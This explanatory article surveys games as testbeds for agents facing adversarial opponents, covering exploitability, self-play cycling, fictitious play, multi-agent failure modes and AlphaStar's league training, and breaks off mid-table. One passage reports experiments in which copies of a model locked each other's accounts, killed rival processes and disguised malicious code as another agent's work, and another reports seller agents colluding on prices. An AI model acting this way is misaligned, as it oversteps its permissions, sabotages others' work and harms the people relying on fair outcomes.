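# StarCraft II, Hanabi, Core War and other games as testbeds for agents that face adversarial opponents

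## Opponents, self-play and exploitability

Machine-learning researchers have used games such as checkers, chess, Go and poker as testbeds. Each game is a standard environment with fixed rules and a score, in which researchers can train programs, run them against one another as often as they like and compare the results. Games are also attractive because they contain opponents. A poker program faces someone who wins exactly what it loses, unlike a program that steers a boat through waves. Researchers have therefore proposed using games to develop systems that must cope with intelligent opponents in general. The candidates include StarCraft II, in which players build and command armies on a map they only partly see; Hanabi, a card game whose players share a single score; and Core War, in which small programs try to disable one another inside a simulated computer.

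Three claims about a game-trained agent are easily confused: that it plays well on average against the opponents at hand, that it is hard to exploit (even an opponent built to beat it gains little), and that it is robust outside the game in which it trained. An agent with a high average score may still be easy to exploit, and being hard to exploit at poker does not by itself imply anything about how an agent will behave elsewhere.

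### Learning from rewards

An agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that assigns a probability to each available action based on what the agent has observed so far. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward, though many games give a reward only at the end, for a win or a loss. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the field as a class of methods for finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

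One large family of these methods works roughly as follows. The agent plays many games with its current policy, and a second network estimates how much reward usually follows from each situation. When an action leads to more reward than estimated, the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make that action slightly more probable in similar situations, or slightly less probable if it leads to less. Then the agent plays again with the adjusted policy. The main strength of this approach is that nobody has to tell the agent how to play well. But the agent learns only about situations that come up in its training games, and in a game with other players, those players largely determine which situations come up.

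For any one player, the other players are part of the environment. Murphy writes the probability of each next situation as an average over the other players' possible actions, weighted by their policies. The agent has an ordinary single-agent problem if those policies stay fixed, but if the other players are also learning, the problem changes while the agent is trying to solve it. A common shortcut is to ignore this change and treat the other players as another source of noise.

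An adversarial opponent differs from noise and from a changed environment because it chooses its actions in response to the agent's. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) models chance, such as dice rolls, as an extra player whose policy is random but never changes. A new map or a stronger wind may differ from everything in training, but it would be the same for any agent. Suppose a policy responds well in thousands of situations and terribly in one. Noise will occasionally lead to that situation, and a new map may or may not, but a competent opponent that knows about it will try to reach it in every game.

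Games differ in how far the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. In a cooperative game, all players receive the same reward, so there is no adversary and the difficulty lies in coordinating. Most situations outside games are mixed-motive, or "general-sum", meaning that the participants' interests partly align and partly conflict. Games also differ in how much players can see. In chess and Go, both players see the whole position. In Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker with a three-card deck, each player receives one card, and a player who holds the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. She needs one strategy for both cases, and she has to consider what her bets reveal.

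### Equilibrium, and how far a policy falls short of it

A best response to a fixed opponent is the policy that scores highest against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player zero-sum game, the highest expected payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the second player can limit it. This number is the value of the game. An equilibrium policy is therefore guaranteed to earn at least the value in expectation against any opponent. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, gives this guarantee as the reason researchers often regard equilibria as optimal in such games. The guarantee applies to the average over many games, so an equilibrium poker player still loses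 some hands.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee. Write $u(p, q)$ for the expected payoff to player 1 when player 1 uses policy $p$ and player 2 uses policy $q$, and $v$ for the value of the game. For player 1's policy alone, the shortfall is

$$v - \min_{q'} u(p, q').$$

In words: the value, minus what the policy earns against the opponent that is worst for it. For a pair of policies, Murphy averages the shortfalls of the two players, and the unknown value $v$ cancels out:

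$$\text{exploitability}(p, q) = \frac{\max_{p'} u(p', q) - \min_{q'} u(p, q')}{2}.$$

The result is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

### A lopsided policy in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to do all of this by hand. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the value of the game is 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. Suppose a policy instead plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Against an opponent that always plays paper, it loses half of the rounds (with rock), ties a quarter (with paper) and wins a quarter (with scissors), so it averages −0.25 a round. The other entries in the table follow in the same way.

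| Policy | Against uniformly random play | Against always rock | Against always paper | Against always scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium (a third each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 50%, paper 25%, scissors 25% | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Always rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Against uniformly random play, the lopsided policy and the policy that always plays rock both score the same as the equilibrium, even though always playing rock is easy to beat. Averaging over the three opponents that each always play one move also hides the lopsided policy's weakness, because +0.25 and −0.25 cancel. Only the worst case distinguishes the policies, with exploitability of 0 for the equilibrium, 0.25 for the lopsided policy and 1 for always playing rock. An average score hides a weakness completely whenever the sampled opponents don't exploit it, or exploit it no more often than they blunder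 elsewhere.

The example also shows the difference between an adversary and a changed environment. Suppose the random opponent shifts to 30% rock, 40% paper and 30% scissors for reasons unrelated to the policy it faces. The lopsided policy then loses 0.025 a round. An opponent that notices the policy's excess of rock switches entirely to paper and wins ten times as much.

The equilibrium policy's guarantee against losses also limits what it can win. In the top row, it averages 0 against every opponent, including one that always plays scissors, which a policy that always played rock would beat by a full point a round. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured this limitation using matches of 1,000 rounds among 43 programs, mostly entries to two competitions from around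 2000 and some of them deliberately weak. Uniformly random play averaged 0.00 points a match. The best program, Greenberg, which predicts its opponent's next move from patterns in the history, averaged 288, and its worst result against any program was a loss of less than 4 points. A program can only make such gains by departing from uniform play, and a better predictor could in principle exploit any departure. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that neither return nor exploitability is enough alone, and that a good agent should both achieve a high return and be hard to exploit.

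Equilibrium policies lose this guarantee when there are more players or when the players' interests are not opposed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium has both prisoners betray each other and serve three years, though they would have served one year each if both had stayed silent. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives a three-player example. Two players can each attack the other or attack a third, who can defend or relax. If the two attack each other while the third relaxes, everyone gets 0. This is an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing alone. An attacker who switched to the third player would take some amount β from her but lose β to the rival, who would now be attacking unopposed. But if both attackers switch to the third player at once, she loses 2β even though she was playing her equilibrium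 policy.

### Estimating the worst case

Working out exploitability exactly means finding a perfect best response, which requires going through the whole tree of possible games. According to Timbers and colleagues this is barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and hopeless for the no-limit version (about $10^{160}$) or Go (about $10^{170}$). Their substitute is to hold the policy fixed, which turns the game into a single-agent problem, and to train an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. (A policy that comes out of such training, made to beat one particular agent and not to play the game well in general, is an adversarial policy.)

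A trained exploiter's gains give a lower bound on a policy's exploitability. In Leduc poker, which is small enough to compute exploitability exactly, a neural-network exploiter gained about 86% as much against random play as a perfect exploiter would have. An exploiter that wins has found a real weakness, but if it fails, the policy may be sound or the exploiter may need more training.

Low exploitability also differs from strength. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with a single losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, though the first is the better player. They suggest considering how much training an exploiter needs as well as how much it wins.

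Ordinary match results are a poor substitute for measuring exploitability. In the same study, a best response would have won about 2.4 a game from a learning agent at Leduc poker, slightly more than from an opponent choosing at random. Yet the agent lost only 0.72 a game to a policy close to equilibrium, which made it look only moderately weak. The same gap appears in larger games. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built on competitive Pokémon battles, trained exploiters won about 100% of games against the highest-rated agents. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents for a digital card game were closely matched head to head but scored 28 points apart against a learner trained to beat them, with only one training run for each.

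### Why self-play can go round in circles

Training an agent requires opponents, and strong ones are scarce. Self-play supplies them by training the agent against copies or past versions of itself. Such an opponent is always available, requires only computing time and improves at the same pace as the learner, so games are neither hopeless nor trivial. The drawback, according to MacQueen and Wright, is that the agents the learner meets after training may behave quite differently from the copies it trained with. In cooperative games this produces partners that cannot work together. If one pair of players has learned that both should choose *a* and another pair that both should choose *b*, a player from each pair will fail together. Researchers therefore use cross-play, which tests separately trained agents with one another.

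In zero-sum games, self-play can cycle without making the agent any less exploitable. The simplest form of self-play trains each new version to beat the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version always plays rock, the best response is paper, then scissors, then rock again. After three rounds of training the agent is back where it began, and its exploitability has been 1, the maximum, at every step. Matches between successive versions would still suggest steady progress, because each version beats its predecessor every time.

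Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that the failure comes from a hidden assumption of transitivity, that a new version which beats the last one should also beat all the earlier ones. This holds in a purely transitive game, where each agent has a rating, the expected result is the difference between the two ratings, and anything that beats the current version is an improvement against everyone. In a purely cyclic game, wins against some agents necessarily come with losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is a sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and few real games are purely one or the other. A chess beginner who learns not to give away her queen improves against everyone, but a StarCraft player who prepares for an early attack may become weaker against a slow build-up.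 *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) describes the design problem as getting better at the transitive part without getting caught in the cycles. It is also hard to tell the two parts apart from a limited sample, since someone who had only ever seen rock and paper would conclude that paper is better.

Lanctot and colleagues trained a simple reinforcement learner that remembered only the last round against a second learner of the same type. When it then played the 43 programs, it lost an average of 531 points a match, and 995 out of a possible 1,000 to its toughest opponent. A version that remembered ten rounds about broke even on average and lost fewer than 9 points to its toughest opponent.

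### Keeping the past opponents

The oldest remedy is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player keeps a tally of everything the other has done so far and plays a best response to the whole tally, not to the latest move. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, traces what happens in rock-paper-scissors when both players do this and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They play rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on, each run two rounds longer than the one before. The actions still go round in a circle. But each run makes up a smaller share of the history than the last, and the overall mixture closes in on a third each:

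| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain per round of a best response to the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |

In fictitious play, the average of a player's past choices becomes less exploitable, but the current choice remains as exploitable as ever. After round 900, the player chooses rock 61 times in a row, and an opponent who knew this would win all 61 rounds. To benefit from fictitious play, one has to use the mixture of all past behaviour rather than the most recent version.

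Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies in fictitious play always approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but convergence can be slow. In rock-paper-scissors, cutting the exploitability to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds, and the mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that no game would be worse than that. Wang disproves the conjecture with a game of ten actions a side, made essentially of three copies of rock-paper-scissors that disrupt one another's convergence. The same improvement in this game takes about a thousand times as many rounds or more. Outside zero-sum games, the average may never settle. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) recounts the classic counterexample, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. His game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors that is not zero-sum and has a single equilibrium, which fictitious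 play never reaches. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) describes how the runs in which players repeat the same actions grow exponentially. The average keeps swinging because the latest run is always a large part of the history.

Training programs for neural networks can save past versions of an agent and draw opponents from them. League training also adds agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others. The argument for these methods is that an agent's results against itself reveal little about its skill, since two equal copies in a symmetric game each win about half the time, however good or bad they are. *Territory Paint Wars*, a 2026 study of a small competitive game, reports an agent whose win rate stayed near 50% in self-play while its win rate outside self-play fell to 21.6%. After the training program began to mix in other opponents,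 agents from ten separate runs won between 56% and 94% of their games against random play.

Plain self-play seems to do more harm in games where the opponent matters more. *PillagerBench* (2025) had a language-model agent play team games in Minecraft against an identical copy of itself and periodically tested it against built-in opponents. In a scenario where the opponent's strategy has little effect on one's own objectives, the agent's average margin against the built-in opponents improved from −8 points to −1.8. In another, where adapting to the opponent is important, the margin fell from +3 to −5.2 because the agent had specialized against its own style. The samples are small, with three repetitions and one test game per opponent at each checkpoint, but the direction of the results matches what theory would predict.

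Keeping old opponents also has drawbacks, which sometimes outweigh the benefits. In the card game Big 2, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that training against the current version produced higher win rates than training against saved versions, by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points for one of the two learning algorithms it compared and 3.7 to 6.1 for the other. The paper's explanation is that old versions make mistakes the learner has already learned to punish, so games against them use up training time. That is plausible, but the comparison relies on win rates and average scores, and practising against old versions may protect an agent against opponents that were not in the test. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) evaluates policies by their worst case because nobody knows during self-play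 which adversary the policy will eventually face.

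## The case for training on competitive games

Since nobody knows which adversaries an agent will eventually face, one option is to train it against many opponents in advance, and games are a convenient place to do so. The argument that this would prepare systems for the world outside the game has four premises:

1. Deployed systems will meet other agents that model them and exploit their weaknesses.
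2. Games supply such opponents cheaply and safely, with a clear score.
3. Training against opponents that also learn produces policies that are hard to exploit.
4. An agent that is hard to exploit in its training game will also be harder to exploit elsewhere.

The claims about deployment and about what games supply are reason enough to test agents in games. The case for training agents in games to make them robust elsewhere depends on all four claims.

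### Agents that model one another

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses Texas hold'em to argue for the first premise. In this form of poker, each player combines two hidden cards with five shared ones. With two players and no betting, there are about $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ possible deals, and a player would only need to estimate the chance that her hand is the best. Betting makes this much harder. Her opponent's bets carry information about his cards, so she has to revise her estimate after each one. He may also bet to mislead her, so she has to estimate his strategy as well as his hand. Her own bets inform him too, and she has to choose them partly for how he will react. Even with simplified betting, the two-player game has a complexity of around $10^{18}$, comparable to a four-player game without betting.

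No player can fully represent the game and the other players, so each relies on a simplified model of them. Manheim claims that any agent acting in a system more complex than its model will make mistakes, and that other agents with their own models add to the complexity. An opponent can look for situations where a player's model is wrong.

Manheim describes these mistakes in terms of a goal and a metric, the measurable stand-in that an agent optimizes. His earlier draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, gives the example of judging basketball players by height. Height helps, but the tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. A metric that works over the ordinary range may fail at the extremes, and hard optimization tends to lead to the extremes. When several agents act on the same system, one agent can push another into such a region, and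 Manheim sorts the ways this happens into five failure modes.

Accidental steering occurs when agents jointly push a system past a point that at least one of them did not anticipate. In one of Manheim's toy models, each agent sees only its own contribution, and the total benefits everyone up to a threshold and harms everyone beyond it. Suppose ten fishing fleets each catch 9 tonnes, and the fish population collapses if the total exceeds 100. One fleet can safely raise its catch to 11 tonnes, but if all ten do, the total reaches 110 and the population collapses. In a coordination failure, agents with potentially compatible goals get in each other's way, as when research groups put so much effort into competing for grants that less research gets done.

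In adversarial optimization, an opponent seeks out the cases that the victim's model handles badly. For example, a chess program might choose the openings its rival plays worst. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent plants false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence. In goal co-option, the opponent controls the computer system that the victim runs on or relies on, and alters the victim's reward, data or output.

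### A toy model of exploitation

Manheim's simplest model of adversarial optimization has a victim that wants a high true value $x$ but sees only a score $X$. The score is right on average, with random errors whose size depends on a variable $y$:

$$X \sim \text{Normal}(x, \sigma^2(y)).$$

The opponent wants $x$ to be low, and it sees both $X$ and $y$.

For example, suppose a purchasing agent always takes the offer with the highest score. One honest offer is worth 5 and always scores 5. A dishonest seller adds ten worthless offers. If the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the agent almost never picks one of them. But the seller knows a type of product for which the standard deviation is 5. If all ten offers are of this type, each outscores the honest one about 16% of the time, and at least one does about 82% of the time. The agent's average gain then falls from 5 to about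 0.9.

The score is unbiased for every offer, so checking offers one at a time would not reveal a systematic error. Testing the agent on randomly chosen markets wouldn't help much either, because if the noisy products make up 1% of the sample, the agent's average gain is 4.96 instead of 5. But the seller can bring the noisy products to every sale.

### How often deployed systems meet exploiters

Manheim summarized the paper in a forum post, *multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, and a commenter objected that most of the list restates known problems. The commenter likened coordination failure to a large prisoner's dilemma, and adversarial optimization to the principal–agent problem, in which someone acting on another's behalf has different interests. Manheim agreed that the list had many connections to existing work. This overlap makes the classification less novel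 but hardly weakens the premise, since problems that economists and lawyers have long studied among people may well recur among machines.

A more serious objection is that exploitation may be too rare to justify training for it. Manheim conceded that the failures so far had caused little disruption, but he expected more sophisticated agents to have more trouble. In one of his examples, two pricing programs drove the price of a biology book on Amazon to about $23.7 million, though neither was designed to exploit the other.

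Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides more direct evidence from experiments with the company's Claude language models. In one, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts sent it overlapping reports, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could have noticed the contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to about 62%, while the newer Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

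In another experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, without being told about one another. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. In Manheim's terms, conflicting instructions had led to spoofing and a fight for control of the machine. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had locked out the others.

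These results only partly support the premise. The lying scout followed a script and did not learn its victim's weaknesses, and the software agents fought because their instructions conflicted. The better results of newer models also suggest that general progress might supply the missing defences without any training on games. Anthropic doubts this because its models already understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives but tended not to act on that knowledge unless prompted, which suggests that agents also need practice.

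### What games supply

The general advantages of games are largely undisputed. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, list a clear measure of success, a simulation that researchers can control precisely and run at scale, and in some cases a pool of skilled human players for comparison. They add that other people set the difficulty of a commercial game, so researchers can't tune it to suit their algorithms. Opponents also reduce the work of building tests. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) compares the effort of creating one single-agent test environment to that of making a new computer game, whereas agents that share an environment naturally set tasks for one another.

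StarCraft II, Hanabi and Core War entered this discussion separately, and Manheim's paper names none of them. Vinyals and colleagues, from DeepMind and the game's developer Blizzard, presented StarCraft II as a benchmark too hard for existing learning methods, not as preparation for adversaries elsewhere. Hanabi has no adversary, but it is relevant because its players can fail to coordinate. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, an undated forum post, describes Core War as close to what the writer needed for studying agents that are part of the world they act on. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) come closer to the full argument in *Digital Red Queen*. They expect language-model systems that interact in the real world to enter arms races, and they propose studying such races first in Core War, where they are contained. In *TanksWorld*, Rivera, Lyons and colleagues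 built a multi-agent game specifically for AI safety research because they considered earlier safety environments too simple or too narrow.

Each advantage in the second premise has its critics, starting with the supply of opponents. The opponents that come with a game are often poor. Vinyals and colleagues say that StarCraft II's built-in computer players follow handwritten rules and use narrow strategies that are easy to exploit. According to *StarCraft+* (2025), agents in many earlier environments trained and were tested against built-in opponents that all behaved alike. An agent that beats them may have learned one fixed opponent's habits. Using opponents that learn is the obvious remedy, but it requires more computing. In *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues call computing cost and training time a key drawback of methods that train a pool of agents together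 with exploiters. Training time can be reduced. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) cites a later StarCraft II system that needed about a sixth of the training time of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game. Still, training on games is inexpensive mainly in comparison with letting real adversaries attack a deployed system.

The safety of training on competitive games is also disputed. An undated forum post, *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, lists multi-agent training among the most dangerous ways to build artificial general intelligence. It claims that standard safety techniques would not work there, but also that such training would make important new ones possible. Kumar and colleagues address part of the worry by noting that Core War programs run entirely inside a simulator. This contains what the programs do during training,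 but leaves open what a more general agent would learn from such training. For example, an agent that has practised bluffing for millions of hands may also have become better at deceiving people.

The clear score also has a drawback. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* reports an analysis by Walsh and colleagues, who rated the characteristics of ten games, including Go, bridge and StarCraft II, and of ten military command processes. They concluded that the military processes were very different from many of the games, mostly because games have fixed, well-defined rules, which AI agents regularly exploit. A possible reply comes from *AlphaStar* (2019), a paper on the role of evolutionary methods in DeepMind's program, which argues that games are valid benchmarks because humans make them for other humans. This helps to show that games demand abilities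 people value, but it is no reason to think an adversary outside the game will follow similar rules.

### Which failures fit inside fixed rules

The effect of fixed rules differs between Manheim's five failures:

| Failure | What a game can reproduce | What fixed rules leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental steering | Joint effects that nobody intended, in games with teams or several players | Thresholds that nobody has met before |
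| Coordination failure | Partners with clashing habits, as in Hanabi | Doubt about whether the partner shares the goal |
| Adversarial optimization | An opponent that seeks out weaknesses, in any competitive game | Attacks that the rules do not allow |
| Input spoofing and filtering | Bluffs in poker, hidden armies in StarCraft II | False data planted before the game begins |
| Goal co-option | Very little, except in Core War | Changes to the victim's reward |

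Of the failure modes Manheim describes, adversarial optimization fits competitive games best. Spoofing fits games with hidden information, but Manheim's definition centres on false evidence in a victim's training data, which an opponent usually cannot access. An agent that keeps learning during play is an exception. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors program predicts moves from the history of the match, an opponent could exploit it by first establishing a false pattern.

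Goal co-option is mostly out of reach in games like poker, where a player can only send legal bets. Manheim writes in his forum post that direct hacking can't easily happen through a defined channel, but that it sometimes does because programmers build channels that can carry arbitrary code. In Core War, programs and data share one memory, so a program can overwrite its opponent's instructions. But scoring happens outside that memory, so no program can change what counts as winning.

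A clear score also removes much of the gap between metric and goal that all of Manheim's failures depend on. Designers want the agent to win, and they measure whether it wins. The remaining gap comes from the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to win, which can be wrong. Designers can bring the gap back by using a substitute reward. For StarCraft II, Vinyals and colleagues offer a running score that rises as a player gathers resources and falls as the player loses units, but they note that it correlates with winning only to some extent. An agent that maximizes this score might hoard resources when it should attack. For the most part, games therefore give agents practice in modelling an opponent but little in coping with a badly specified goal.

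### Opponents as a source of new problems

The third premise, that learning opponents produce policies that are hard to exploit, owes much to an idea about where new skills come from. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) start from what they call the "problem problem". An agent stops improving once it has mastered its environment, so researchers have to keep designing new ones. Their example is a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to place the stones along the edge, it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this into a game that people have studied for millennia.

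They hypothesize that interacting learners can produce such problems for one another without a designer, and call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. In a two-player zero-sum game, it works roughly as follows. The first player learns a best response to the second player's current policy. The second player now does worse, so a different policy becomes more rewarding, and ordinary reward-seeking leads towards it. Once the second player finds that policy, the first player's best response is out of date. Neither player needs a special incentive to explore, because the most rewarding policy keeps changing.

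Each player also has to learn which strategy to use and how to carry it out. A StarCraft player who meets an early attack for the first time may see at once that she should defend, but still has to learn to place buildings and move units quickly enough. A change of strategy by one side can therefore force the other to learn skills it would otherwise never have needed. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2018) argued similarly in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* that self-play in a competitive environment can produce behaviour far more complex than the environment itself.

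Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety to solve the problem problem, and answer "Perhaps not." An autocurriculum can cycle the way self-play does in rock-paper-scissors, and for machines they again suggest keeping past opponents. They suggest that humans avoided such cycles through their unusually long cultural memory. They also note that some forgetting is harmless. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained by self-play, rediscovered several sequences known to human experts and later dropped some of them in favor of new variations.

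But even an endless supply of new problems would not establish the premise. The autocurriculum hypothesis is about innovation, which depends on the opponents an agent meets during training. Exploitability depends on the opponent that would do best against the agent, even if that opponent never appears in training.

### Whether self-play corrects its own errors

Leibo and colleagues argue that an agent in self-play learns to exploit its own errors, which pushes it to correct them. Manheim, by contrast, writes that self-play seems particularly likely to reinforce errors in an agent's model, because the feedback depends on that model. He compares this to a system that predicts high crime in certain areas. The police send more officers there, find more crime as a result and feed the figures back into the system, whose prediction then appears to have been right.

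Training an agent against copies of itself can correct errors that the copies exploit by chance, but it can also preserve errors that make the copies less likely to find them. Suppose a Go program wrongly rates a certain kind of position as safe. If its copy happens to attack there, the program loses, and training lowers its estimate of the position. But the copy shares that estimate, so it rarely tries the attack and plays it badly when it does. Each failed attempt then reinforces the error.

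Separate exploiters are worth training because they need not share the agent's estimates of which attacks work. Saved versions of the agent help less, because many of them may have the same blind spot. Exploiters are still limited by their own training, however. The forum post *Why multi-agent safety is important* warns that the real world may contain agents not seen in training, including smarter ones. A designer can partly test for this by holding some opponents out of training, but those opponents also come from a pool that somebody chose.

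There are also general reasons for doubt. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that machine-learning systems are exploitable by default and that extensive research on adversarial robustness has made only modest progress. In *Multi-Agent Vulnerabilities in Superhuman AI*, Gleave says that if AI systems are robust anywhere, we would expect it in two-player zero-sum games, where performing well is almost the same as being hard to exploit. But he and his colleagues found a simple strategy that beats several superhuman Go programs. A defender of the premise can reply that those programs did not train against dedicated exploiters. The dispute is then about which training method to use and how much of it is enough.

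### What would have to carry over

The fourth premise could mean that the trained agent itself is harder to exploit in a new setting, or that the training method works again when researchers apply it from scratch elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues suggest the second meaning when they propose applying their algorithm to real cybersecurity. Success there would show that Core War was a good place to develop the method, but not that a program evolved in Core War was useful outside it. The four-premise argument holds only if the trained agent itself retains something from its training in the new setting.

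Skills learned in competitive games seem more likely to transfer to other tasks in a language model than in a network built for one game. A policy network for StarCraft II takes in map features and outputs game commands, so it can't accept another task's inputs without modification. A language model can both read the rules of a poker game and negotiate a contract, so whatever it learned about checking claims or anticipating reactions could in principle apply in both. Anthropic's call for environments that exert the kinds of social pressure that evolution exerted on people is close to this idea, though Anthropic does not claim that competitive games would be enough.

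The strongest reason for doubt is that most situations outside games are mixed-motive. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player has no reason to volunteer helpful information, so an agent trained only on such games could reasonably learn to distrust everything the other side tells it. That distrust would have helped against the lying scout, but it could do harm in another of Anthropic's experiments, in which four agents had to choose between two options. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and each agent also held private facts that were needed to identify the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%, though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. To solve the task, agents had to speak up against an apparent consensus and believe others who did. Anthropic concludes that making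 agents more sceptical of everything would fix the first problem but worsen the second.

Two-player zero-sum games also leave out collusion, since the players can't both gain from it. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each instructed to maximize its own profit, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those without one still matched prices through the public listings. Adding cooperative and mixed-motive games to the training would address some of this, but it would also make the score harder to interpret, because no single number can replace exploitability once agents have to decide whom to trust.

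## StarCraft II: hidden information and strategies that beat one another in circles

In a one-on-one game of StarCraft II, one player's win is the other's loss, so exploitability is well defined, but the game is far too large for anyone to compute it. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings, and starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, an army, new buildings or research into better technology. A player who loses all her buildings loses the game.

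Players see enemy units only when their own units are close enough (the "fog of war"), but they can send units to scout what the opponent is building. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), contrast this with poker, where players cannot scout each other's cards. Scouting matters because the right army depends on the opponent's army. Ground units that cannot shoot upwards are useless against aircraft, and by the time the aircraft arrive, it may be too late to build anything else.

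The game also runs in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the main paper on DeepMind's AlphaStar, describes games of about ten minutes that take tens of thousands of time steps and thousands of actions. For each action, AlphaStar chooses what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before observing the game again, which gives about $10^{26}$ possible choices per step. The agent learns whether it has won only at the end, so a decision in the second minute may get its reward eight minutes later.

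Strategies in StarCraft II also beat one another in cycles. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* gives the example of three types of Protoss unit that counter one another roughly like rock, paper and scissors. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million cycles of three agents among those that DeepMind saved during training. In each cycle, every agent won at least 70% of its games against the next.

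### Learning from human games first

AlphaStar's training began with imitation because trial and error alone rarely finds a new strategy in StarCraft. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will handle them badly at first and lose more often, so the training algorithm will discourage aircraft. The agent would have to get thousands of steps right by chance to discover that aircraft are useful.

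DeepMind trained a neural network on 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth of the rankings. The network received what the player could see and learned to predict the player's next action. Nine times out of ten, it also received a summary of the strategy that the player went on to use, such as the first 20 buildings and units. One network could therefore play many strategies, and DeepMind could choose one by supplying its summary. DeepMind then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Before any reinforcement learning, it won 96% of its Protoss-against-Protoss games against Elite, one of the game's stronger built-in computer players, and was rated above 84% of human players on the public ladder.

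DeepMind then trained AlphaStar with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. To keep the human strategies in use, it penalized the agent when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network, and in some games gave it extra reward for following a strategy summary drawn at random from the human data. DeepMind also limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it move a camera around the map as a human does, so that it couldn't win through speed alone.

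### The league

Self-play in StarCraft II can cycle through strategies that beat one another, as in rock-paper-scissors. According to the DeepMind post, even training against a mixture of all earlier versions did not produce strong agents. DeepMind compares its solution to practising with friends, who expose the flaws in one player's game and don't need to beat everyone else.

AlphaStar's league had twelve learning agents, four for each race. At intervals, the training program saved a frozen copy of each agent, which stayed in the league as a possible opponent. By the end there were almost 900 of these. The agents came in three types:

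| Agent | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main agent (one per race) | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter (one per race) | Current main agents; while it wins less than 20% of the time, earlier versions of them in half of its games | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Every time a copy joins |
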